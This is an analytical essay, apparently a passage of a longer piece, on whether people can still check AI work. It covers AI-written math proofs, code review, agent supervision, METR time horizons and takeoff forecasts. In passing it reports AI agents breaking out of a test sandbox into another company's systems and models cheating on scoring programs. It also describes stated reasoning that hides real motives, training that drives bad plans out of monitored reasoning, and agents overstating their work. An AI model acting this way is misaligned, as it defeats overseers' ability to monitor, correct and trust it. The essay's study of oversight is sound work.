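On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by an internal model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking.

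The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other papers to correct proofs and clarify claims and assumptions. It said its own audit had found the problems, so these 17 papers are a poor guide to how many errors outside referees will find.

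Nobody has published a count of how many of the 722 papers have Lean proofs. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was sharing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and would add more. A company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Full verification may involve more than a Lean proof, so more than half of the results could have one.

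The unverified half is riskier than it may sound because the model attempted so many problems. To use invented numbers, suppose it solved 350 of the 4,000 and produced a wrong but convincing proof in one in a hundred of the other 3,650 attempts. About 37 of the published results would then be wrong, which is nearly one in ten, even though convincing errors were rare. Lean removes such errors from the results it covers. It would have rejected a step with the wrong sign, although an AI translating the proof into Lean might have fixed the step there and left the mistake in the paper.

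Mathematicians could referee the manuscripts by hand. If each took 40 hours, the whole release would take about 29,000 hours, or 14 people working for a year. That is not much for a whole profession, but few people know any one of the topics well enough, and they have work of their own. The main obstacle is therefore lack of time, and OpenAI made the shortage worse by choosing to publish everything at once. Reviewers' ability may also be an obstacle, since Hindustan Times described recent papers from AI labs as almost impenetrable to human minds. But readers can fail to follow a badly written proof even if they would have understood a clear one, so this doesn't yet show that the mathematics is beyond people.

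Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new, so finding borrowed ideas still takes people who know the field. In August, experts read a nearly 250-page paper containing earlier results by Astra. They told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said there had been no progress on those problems for at least a decade.

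### A proof that its checkers don't fully understand

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It released the model's work on two of them, a geometrical conjecture about rotating a needle and a long-held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. It withheld the work on the third, which concerns Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Solving another of the Millennium Prize Problems requires proving that the theory is mathematically sound and predicts no massless particles. The model's proof addresses only soundness.

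A committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI checked whether the Lean version matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that the members declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. The committee published the roughly million-line Lean code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which its members said they "do not claim to fully understand".

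These experts accepted a result without fully following the argument for it. Their confidence rests on Lean and on their own reading of the formal statement. That statement is harder to check than the one in the Navier–Stokes case, because defining what it means for such a theory to exist takes many advanced definitions. If one of them is wrong, the proof could be valid but prove the wrong theorem. Since the code is public, other specialists can look for mistakes in the definitions, and their agreement would be stronger evidence than that of a committee chosen by the company.

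The committee members probably lacked the time to understand the proof, so their remark doesn't show that it is beyond human understanding. If they began reading on the day of the announcement, they would have had to get through about 76 pages a day, and nobody masters research mathematics at that rate. Others can't read the proof because OpenAI and the committee have chosen not to release it.

At a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October, Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, complained that the AI labs were doing only one part of the job. An advisory group that OpenAI had consulted about the October manuscripts made a similar point more gently. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the group called the release the start of a process and said that people still needed time to understand the work and fit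 it into existing knowledge.

Developers can still train models to prove theorems. Once people have agreed on a theorem's statement, Lean can check every attempted proof, so it is nearly obvious whether a formal proof is correct. But people continue to read papers slowly to judge whether a proof explains anything or whether the theorem was worth proving.

### Software: more changes, same revert rate

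Most software has no formal specification to check it against. Developers run tests, and another person reads each proposed change. The tests cover only the cases somebody chose and are sometimes wrong, as the audits of coding benchmarks found. The reviewer can ask whether the change solves the right problem, opens a security hole or will confuse the next programmer.

A July 2026 study by He and co-authors covered 802 developers working with AI. Their pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) rose to 2.09 times the baseline. The share that reviewers merged into the code stayed flat, and so did the share that was later undone.

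These figures are evidence against a collapse in quality. If AI had made many changes that obviously broke the code, people would have reverted more of them. But people revert a change only when they notice a fault and think it serious enough to undo the whole change instead of patching it. The table uses invented numbers to show how much outcomes could differ at the same revert rate.

| | Pull requests | Faulty | Noticed and reverted | Revert rate | Faults left in the code |
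|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 4 | 2 | 2% | 2 |
| Same quality, same attention | 209 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 2% | 4.2 |
| Worse code, less attention | 209 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 2% | 12.5 |
| Better code, closer attention | 209 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 2% | 0 |

Even if quality and attention hold steady, twice as many faults stay in the code, because there are twice as many changes. A flat merge rate is just as ambiguous, since reviewers may be applying the same standard to work of the same quality, or a lower standard to worse work. They may also be paying less attention to each change. If total review time didn't grow, each pull request got about 48% as much of it as before.

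Researchers could find out which row is most accurate by measuring review time, or by having experts re-examine a random sample of merged changes some months later. Until they do, flat revert rates are not enough to establish how good the code is.

A competent programmer can judge most pull requests, so reviewers who fall behind are generally short of time rather than ability. Their employer can usually fix that by adding reviewers or accepting fewer changes.

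### The Bun port

The port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, had a much higher ratio of code to people. Porting a program means rewriting it for a new setting, such as another programming language, while keeping its behaviour the same. One engineer supervised the Bun port, which covered 535,496 lines in 11 days.

That is about 48,700 lines a day, or roughly 100 a minute over an eight-hour day. Even at a fast 500 lines an hour, one person would need 1,071 hours, or about 27 working weeks, to read it all. The engineer could direct the work, read samples and investigate failures, but could not have reviewed the port line by line.

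Tests can cover more of a port than of most software, because the old program provides a reference for correct output. Developers can give both versions the same input and investigate any difference in the results. They can also reuse tests that people wrote for the old version before any AI was involved, so the model did not influence the choice of tests.

Even so, the new code might crash on an input nobody tried, or contain a security hole that doesn't affect normal output. Comparing outputs also can't show whether people will be able to maintain the code. A human reader would look for these problems, but one supervisor couldn't read most of the code this way.

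About seven engineers could read the whole port in a month. Many companies could supply them, so I count the missing review as a choice to rely on tests. That may have been sensible, since the tests for a port can be very good. Relying on tests would be much riskier for half a million lines of new software, where there is no old version to compare with and people may still disagree about what the program should do.

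### Supervising agents as they work

People can review finished code before running it, but an agent can delete files, send out private data or spend money while it works, so a check afterwards may come too late. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents being tested broke out of their isolated environment and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, an AI company, according to ETV Bharat. Such a break-in is easy to recognise as bad behaviour, but people have to notice it in time.

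For this reason, many agents ask the user for permission before they act. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, reviewed research on this kind of supervision and concluded that it often works badly in practice. Users have to approve one request after another, and many stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. The record of an agent's plans, tools and actions is long and technical, and it grows faster than anyone can read it. Careful checks also delay the work users are trying to get done.

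Experienced developers take shortcuts when checking an agent's work. In one study that the review describes, they assumed that the agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They became so unfamiliar with the code that they struggled to fix even simple problems. Experts also rely on agents too much just outside their specialty, such as when a programmer uses one to write in a language they don't know well.

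The fatigue can affect training, much as users' liking for agreeable answers may have done in the GPT-4o update. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training on their approvals will favour confident summaries and plans that leave out awkward details. Such outputs make careful supervision harder.

The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues contains no new data. Some of its evidence comes from users' own accounts, and some from studies of chatbots or essay writing rather than agents. The evidence gives good reason to doubt that an approval means somebody checked, but it doesn't show how often harmful actions get through.

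They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions whose consequences the user has to foresee. That difference will make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail. Much of the fatigue comes from poor design, and could be reduced if an agent asked only about actions with serious consequences, or finished a piece of work and presented all the changes together. Among other remedies, Mitchell and colleagues suggest having users write down their own view before they see the agent's, and not assigning supervision to people who benefit when the agent's work is approved quickly.

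An organisation can estimate what share of errors its supervisors catch by planting known ones. Suppose it hides 20 errors in a month of agents' work and the supervisors catch 12, or 60%. If they also caught 30 genuine errors, there were probably about 50 in all, and 20 got through. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%, which would put the number missed between about 8 and 45. The method assumes that genuine errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. If they are harder to spot, supervisors will miss more than the estimate suggests.

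In most of these cases, a user could judge a single request by reading it carefully, but there are so many requests that users don't have time to read them all that way. The lack of time often results from a choice, for example when an employer rewards people for how much work they get out of their agents and not for how many mistakes they catch.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Supervisors can't always tell from an agent's actions why it picked a tool or changed its plan. But many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer or act, and supervisors can read that too. If a model writes that it will skip a slow test and report success, a supervisor can catch it even when the final report looks flawless.

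Reading a model's written reasoning works as a check only if that reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour, and it doesn't always. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which models' stated reasoning didn't match the causes of their actions. OpenAI said in September 2026 that reading written reasoning had become a less dependable way to evaluate GPT-6 Astra.

Training can weaken this check even when no one intends it, as Irving's story about consistency training showed. The danger is more direct if developers penalise a model whenever it writes down a bad plan, because the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up such plans or by leaving them out of the text. After such training, written reasoning that contains no bad plans is weaker evidence of good behaviour.

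AI agents can also produce far more text than people can read. The agents working on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens. Developers can have a second model search the text and pass suspicious passages to a person, but this is assisted checking. People outside the company can read very little. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, but it included abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families.

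OpenAI chose to provide summaries, and people could read the full volume with enough time. But misleading reasoning would leave even a careful reader with a month to spare with the wrong explanation. It is the clearest case here of people being unable to check. People can often still judge the work itself by other means, so losing this check doesn't put every task Astra does beyond human evaluation.

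### How a choice can become an inability

The causes can also change over time. A programmer who stops reading an agent's code to save an hour could go back to reading it tomorrow. After a few years of not reading it, the programmer may no longer understand the system well enough to judge a change to it. Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are less prepared to take over when something goes wrong.

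Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people who use AI heavily lose skills and become less alert to mistakes. They are especially concerned about beginners, who may never learn a job well enough to supervise an agent that does it. The evidence doesn't yet show how large or lasting the effect is. One remedy they propose is for people to regularly do some of their work without AI, though the organisation would then save less time than it hoped.

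If people's ability to evaluate work declines substantially, estimates of when AI will surpass that ability need to account for the decline. In some jobs, people could lose the ability to evaluate the work even if the AI systems doing it stopped improving.

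## Estimates of when the limit will be reached

No one has measured how fast AI is approaching the limit of human evaluation. Forecasters mostly rely on a related measure, the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced in 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people.

### How METR measures a time horizon

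METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so that one very slow attempt counts for less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares these people to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the project would probably finish sooner.

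An AI agent then attempts each task six times, a program scores the attempts, and METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. A simplified version is:

p = 1 / (1 + t/h)

Here t is the time a person needs and h is the 50% horizon. If h is two hours, the agent succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks, 80% of the time on half-hour tasks and 20% of the time on eight-hour tasks. (METR also fits how steeply the curve falls.)

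A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. When METR tested it on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

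*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and got a doubling time of 89 days. Later estimates by other groups were about four months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. She had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low, and in the same piece she raised her guess to over 100 hours, if horizons could still be measured by then.

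### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above that length are unreliable with its current tasks. Most tasks in the original measurements took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A strong model passes nearly all of them, so METR has to extend the curve past most of the data to estimate the task length at which the model would fail half the time.

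Small differences in the results can change the horizon a lot. On the simplified curve, a model that passes 80% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of 32 hours, and one that passes 90% has a horizon of 72. If the suite has ten tasks of that length, the two models differ by a single task. Cotra reported a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours, and noted that METR had often guessed the human times for its longest tasks. In March, METR fixed a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less (METR, 2026).

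Cheating, in which a model passes a test by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, has an even larger effect. Suppose a model passes nine of ten eight-hour tasks but cheats on three of them. Its horizon on the simplified curve is 72 hours if METR counts the cheating as success, 48 hours if it excludes those three tasks, and 12 hours if it counts them as failures. METR's June 2026 result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended on how cheating was counted, and METR did not consider the figures robust. Programs and people look for suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide how to score them, so even a benchmark with automatic scoring depends on people recognising when a pass is genuine.

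Time horizon is also an uneven measure of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth may have been easier than it appears on the chart, which is a reason for caution about extrapolating the trend.

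METR released longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Why a time horizon does not date the limit

A time horizon measures what AI can do on tasks with known scoring, not what people can judge, so we can't use it to predict when AI will pass the limit of human evaluation. METR picks tasks with clear criteria that a program can check, and a program could check a model's work on even a ten-year task of this kind. The cat picture that might hide a message takes a model only seconds to make, but nobody can check it.

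Horizons also differ for other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in areas such as self-driving and computer use, but very different horizon lengths. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when their work is judged as a whole instead of by running tests.

There is a similar gap in real research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents were completing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of no more than about three hours, much shorter than on METR's tests. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

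Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He may be right that the chart overstates current ability, but progress on real tasks has not been slow. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones in March, and both rates at least doubled over the next seven months.

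METR's November tests included tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's employees didn't consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results suggest that AI is still below human level on some hard-to-check tasks. But the first test relies on METR's staff to recognise a good evaluation, so it would stop working if models designed evaluations that the staff couldn't judge.

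If AI is weaker at hard-to-check work, people may take longer to start relying on it for that work, which would delay reaching the limit. That depends on people noticing the weakness. A model fails half the tasks at its 50% horizon, and someone who wants to use its results needs to know which ones are wrong. METR's programs can check the results of a coding task, but a person has to judge a research plan.

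Another time horizon, for tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning, is more relevant to oversight because supervisors have no reasoning to read. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough range of 15 to 40 minutes for the 50% horizon. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected such horizons to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. The new estimate is uncertain because Astra scored near the top of their test. Supervisors may still lose the ability to check a model's work by reading its reasoning years earlier than the researchers expected.

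### What one check would cost

Horizons do help with the narrower question of how long people would need to check the work if no program could check it. Suppose the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, and checking a task takes 10% of the time a person would need to do it. One check would then take 1.6 hours at the start, 12.8 hours after a year and about 102 hours after two years.

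The 10% is a guess, so the table also gives results for other shares. The last two columns show how long it would take for a single check to fill a 40-hour week, with one column assuming that horizons double only every seven months.

| Checking time as a share of doing time | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | Months until one check takes 40 hours | The same, if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
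| 1% | 10 minutes | 1.3 hours | 10 hours | 32 | 56 |
| 10% | 1.6 hours | 12.8 hours | 102 hours | 19 | 33 |
| 50% | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours | 9 | 16 |

If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, reducing the effort of checking to a tenth delays the 40-hour mark by only about 13 months. AI probably starts with a much shorter horizon on most hard-to-check work than on METR's coding tasks. If that horizon starts at two hours instead of 16, every date comes a year later.

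Longer tasks don't by themselves increase the total time spent checking. If every check takes 10% of the time needed to do the work, one reviewer can keep up with the output of ten people, whether it comes as many short tasks or a few long ones. Total checking time grows when AI does more work than people used to do. But a developer who trains on human verdicts gets only one verdict from each check, so longer checks mean more reviewer time for the same number of verdicts. Making as many comparisons as InstructGPT used would occupy 40 people for a year if each comparison took 1.6 hours, and about 2,600 people if each took 102 hours.

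After about 27 months, one check at the 10% rate takes the reviewer in this example more than a month of full-time work. The reviewer is no less competent than before and might still reach the right verdict, but few employers would pay for such a long check every time. People can therefore reach the limit because checking is too expensive, before the work becomes too hard to understand.

The share may change as tasks get longer. For a proof in Lean, people mostly check the statement, so the share can be tiny. It may grow if a flaw depends on how distant parts of a project fit together. The doubling time could also change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October as between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding is uncertain and comes from tasks that are easy to check.

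### Hubinger and Leike think the hard part is still ahead

Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment methods. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025, he wrote that developers had "not really" faced the problem of overseeing systems smarter than themselves yet. He said AI help was sometimes useful for following what models had done, but only because the models did so much, not because any of it was fundamentally beyond human understanding.

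Leike now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet, so the two lines on his chart have not yet crossed. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who described agents overstating their work, similarly told Transformer that a lot would start to break down once models were far beyond human ability.

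Hubinger mainly asked whether people can tell when a model has behaved badly, which can be much easier than telling whether its research is right. He also treated having too much to read as a different problem from being unable to understand it, whereas the limit of human evaluation includes both. Hubinger could therefore be right that nothing is fundamentally beyond people, even though nobody could have kept up with the agents working on Navier–Stokes.

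Others think human judgement already fails on some tasks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues this about parts of AI safety research, and Leike suspects it is true of economic policy. If they are right, people reached the limit on this work before AI arrived, and the date depends on when AI becomes good enough, or cheap enough, for people to hand the work over routinely.

### Replies to Hubinger

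The longest reply came from Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former AI safety researcher who thinks current methods will probably be enough. He accepted that models aren't reliably smarter than people yet, but expected them to become so gradually. He argued that an aligned model can help people supervise a slightly better one, which can then help with the next. He added that the new model is weaker than its supervisor for most of its training, so developers can instil good values early.

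One commenter pointed to an experiment in which people working with an AI assistant did better than either did alone. Another objected that this probably worked because people and AI had different strengths, and the benefit might disappear once AI was better at nearly everything. A researcher who had worked on a follow-up agreed. Some participants seemed to answer the questions they knew and defer to the model on the rest, and in one test they were right less often when they talked to the model for longer. The experiment is therefore evidence that two judges with different strengths can help each other, but weak evidence about supervising a model that is better than both.

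Hubinger agreed that using each model to supervise the next was the main hope. But he thought progress was exponential, so the gap between one model and the next would keep growing. He added that Anthropic still relied extensively on people reviewing models' behaviour, so nobody had yet shown that the plan could work without them.

A third commenter, who had worked on a capability index at Epoch AI, asked what units Hubinger was using. On that index, and in ratings based on how often one chatbot beats another, the gaps looked roughly constant. METR's results could fit this too. Suppose an older model succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, and a two-hour task splits neatly into two of them. The older model completes both halves only 25% of the time, while a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds 50% of the time. The same comparison holds for a four-hour task after the next doubling. Hubinger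 replied that many tasks, including overseeing a smarter system, don't split this way, and that AI companies' revenue was also growing exponentially.

The best unit depends on what people need to know. The cost of human checking depends on hours, which are growing exponentially, and this supports Hubinger's view. Whether the last model can catch the next one's mistakes depends more on their relative ability, and the gap between them could plausibly stay constant. But the overseers' frequent failures in Engels and colleagues' games suggest that even a constant gap isn't necessarily safe.

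In another reply, a commenter questioned whether there is a qualitative limit at all. Drawing on the physicist David Deutsch, they suggested that people could in principle understand anything an AI could think, so supervision would always be a matter of time and effort. That would make the checking-cost table more important.

### Irving expects superintelligence within a few years

In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving gave two to three years as the most likely time until full superintelligence, though he hoped it would take longer. He thought the main uncertainty was whether AI would become good at fuzzy tasks, such as planning and using intuition, in addition to tasks with clear rewards. He expected the fuzzy skills to lag, but not by years.

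He doesn't think this needs a sudden breakthrough. He believes, but isn't certain, that AI companies have been training reasoning models on other models' critiques as well as on automatic checks, which works up to a point for somewhat fuzzy tasks. As people use the models, companies also learn what kinds of data are missing and can buy or generate more. Each round makes models useful for tasks a little further from the ones a program can score.

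This makes it plausible that AI will soon reach the limit of what people can evaluate. It is less clear that AI can go much further this way, because somebody has to recognise good data and notice when a model's critiques are wrong. The METR and OpenAI results confirm that AI lags on judgement and on real research, but they don't show whether it will catch up in months or years.

Irving's forecast is compatible with Hubinger's and Leike's view because it concerns what might come by about 2029, while they describe models up to early 2026.

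### What the general forecasts date

Most published forecasts estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) extrapolates the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, while OpenAI's September report on research acceleration sets a target. In April, the AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, estimated that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Naam criticises the project's work along with other influential forecasts. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from METR's study of Anthropic. Metaculus collects predictions from the public, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction.

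| Source | What it dates | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI that could do tasks taking a person weeks, if the trend holds | 2027 |
| Influential forecasts, as Naam describes them | AI that can do tasks taking a person years | 2027 |
| thezvi | Full recursive self-improvement, on a naive extrapolation | Within a year of November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Its target for an automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
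| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Irving | Superintelligence | About 2028–29 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | The same | 2050 (median) |

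Much of the spread comes from differences between these events. People might be able to check a weeks-long coding project easily if it has good tests, so Anthropic's forecast could come true well before the limit. The Institute's definition is much more demanding, because a single occupation where AI falls short would delay the date. People would probably reach the limit in many fields before then. The Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

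None of these forecasts is about when people will stop being able to judge AI's work. The closest survey question came from the research group AI Impacts, which asked AI researchers in 2023 whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only about 20% of respondents gave this better than even odds. People don't always need those reasons to judge the work, as Go shows, so the researchers' pessimism matters most for work that people can judge only from the system's explanation.

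## Whether work people can check is enough to transform society

AI could transform society before its work becomes too hard for people to evaluate, but only if enough of the economy is work that AI can do and people can check. People who expect weaker systems to change the world before the strongest ones exist have mostly argued about how fast and how large AI's effects will be. They have written much less about whether people can check AI's work, so their arguments alone don't show that transformation will come first.

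### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

The best-known version of the argument is Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. ("Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from a useful tool to something far more capable than people.) The essay argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a very powerful one, and that this weaker AI will already transform the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, criticized the essay passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript that ends with the two arguing directly.

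The essay's test is whether world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano predicted that it would. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, so if he is right, the world will change enormously before output first doubles in a single year.

Even so, people might have little warning. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a simple case in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table shows this case with human output fixed at 1.

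| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. It then doubles in one year, so Christiano's prediction narrowly comes true. But growth in year 2 would look like only a strong boom, and three years later the economy would be more than three times as big. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the economy would grow by only about an eighth in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the prediction would fail.

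*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* measures takeoff by what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could automate 100%. Assuming human-level AI arrives by 2100, the paper gives about a 10% chance that this takes less than three months and about a 25% chance that it takes less than a year, though it describes these odds as not robust. This measure is more useful than the growth figures for dating the limit, because AI could become able to do work that people can't judge long before those figures change.

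### Narrow systems before general ones

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached a similar conclusion without using growth figures. In an 80,000 Hours interview (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*), he argued that AI systems gain abilities unevenly, a few tasks at a time, and that the range of tasks a single system can do also grows gradually.

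The first fully general AI system can't arrive until AI has mastered the last ability it lacks. Suppose AI surpasses people at 99 of 100 kinds of work by 2030 but takes until 2040 to master the last one. Fully general AI would arrive in 2040, but most of the change would happen earlier. Garfinkel thought the first fully general system might follow many "extremely transformative systems" that were already superintelligent in various ways.

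He also expected smaller failures in those earlier systems to reveal safety problems. Like Christiano's learning period, this depends on people recognising the failures. Even a narrow system, such as one that only designs economic policies, can do work that nobody can judge. Garfinkel's argument therefore gives a good reason to expect transformation before fully general AI, but a weaker reason to expect it before AI must do tasks that people cannot evaluate.

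### The value of automating ordinary work

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, 2025) makes a more specific case. It responds to the leaders of AI companies, who often expect AI's greatest effects to come through research and development (R&D).

American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett estimated that private and public R&D together contributed about 0.4 percentage points of this, or a fifth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and much of the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. Erdil and Barnett concluded that AI would create most of its value by doing whatever people are already paid to do.

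They also doubted that AI would automate researchers' jobs first. An American occupational survey lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and they judged that only six required only abstract reasoning. The others included preparing tissue samples, using laboratory equipment and directing studies. An AI that could do all 14 could also do most other jobs, so they expected "a series of highly disruptive waves of automation" before any explosion in growth.

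Their estimates describe past growth, and R&D may be worth more than they suggest because its benefits spread well beyond the firm that pays for it. They considered this objection and replied that even if R&D drove all growth in productivity not explained by labour and capital, one set of published estimates would still make extra R&D only half as powerful as extra labour. (The possibility that AI speeds up AI research is a separate matter, and they thought a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably limit it.)

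This supports the view that AI will transform society before it must do tasks people cannot evaluate, if people can check most ordinary work. They often can. For example, a bookkeeper can check an invoice, and a shop manager can count the stock. But listening to a customer call takes as long as making it, and a school may need a year to find out whether a new way of teaching works. Epoch AI's article doesn't estimate how much of the work firms pay for is quick to check.

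According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil thought AI would take more than 30 years to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. If Erdil is right, AI's work in many fields could become too hard for people to evaluate decades before AI transforms the economy, even if ordinary work accounts for nearly all of the eventual change.

### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden break

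Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until a superintelligent AI abruptly killed everyone. In his exchange with Christiano, he accepted that a slightly weaker system would exist first, but denied that its effect would be only slightly smaller. He argued that chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but have never got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also knew of no company with 95% of Amazon's ideas and 10% of its market value.

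He compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron triggers reactions that release more neutrons. A tiny change in the reactor's design can determine whether the reaction dies out or runs away. If each generation has 0.999 times as many neutrons as the last, the number falls toward zero, but if it has 1.001 times as many, the number grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations.

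Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make every version of an AI as useful as they can. He also expected that when AI overtook human researchers at improving AI, it would be working at about their pace. Its impact would then take about a year to double, so he saw no reason to expect the change within days or seconds.

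Yudkowsky also argued that a weaker AI might be able to transform the economy but never get permission. Governments could already raise output greatly by allowing more migration and house building, he wrote, but they forbid much of it, and they would forbid AI from building the houses too. He added that researchers could design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic. Christiano conceded part of this. He thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day changed their minds.

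Christiano also predicted huge investment in computer chips and AI research before the end, with trillions of dollars of spending and probably trillions in revenue. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. In 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion between them on data centres and other capital, according to Tom's Hardware. That looks more like Christiano's prediction, although not all of it is for AI. World growth has stayed ordinary, as Yudkowsky expected, but Christiano didn't predict it would have changed by now.

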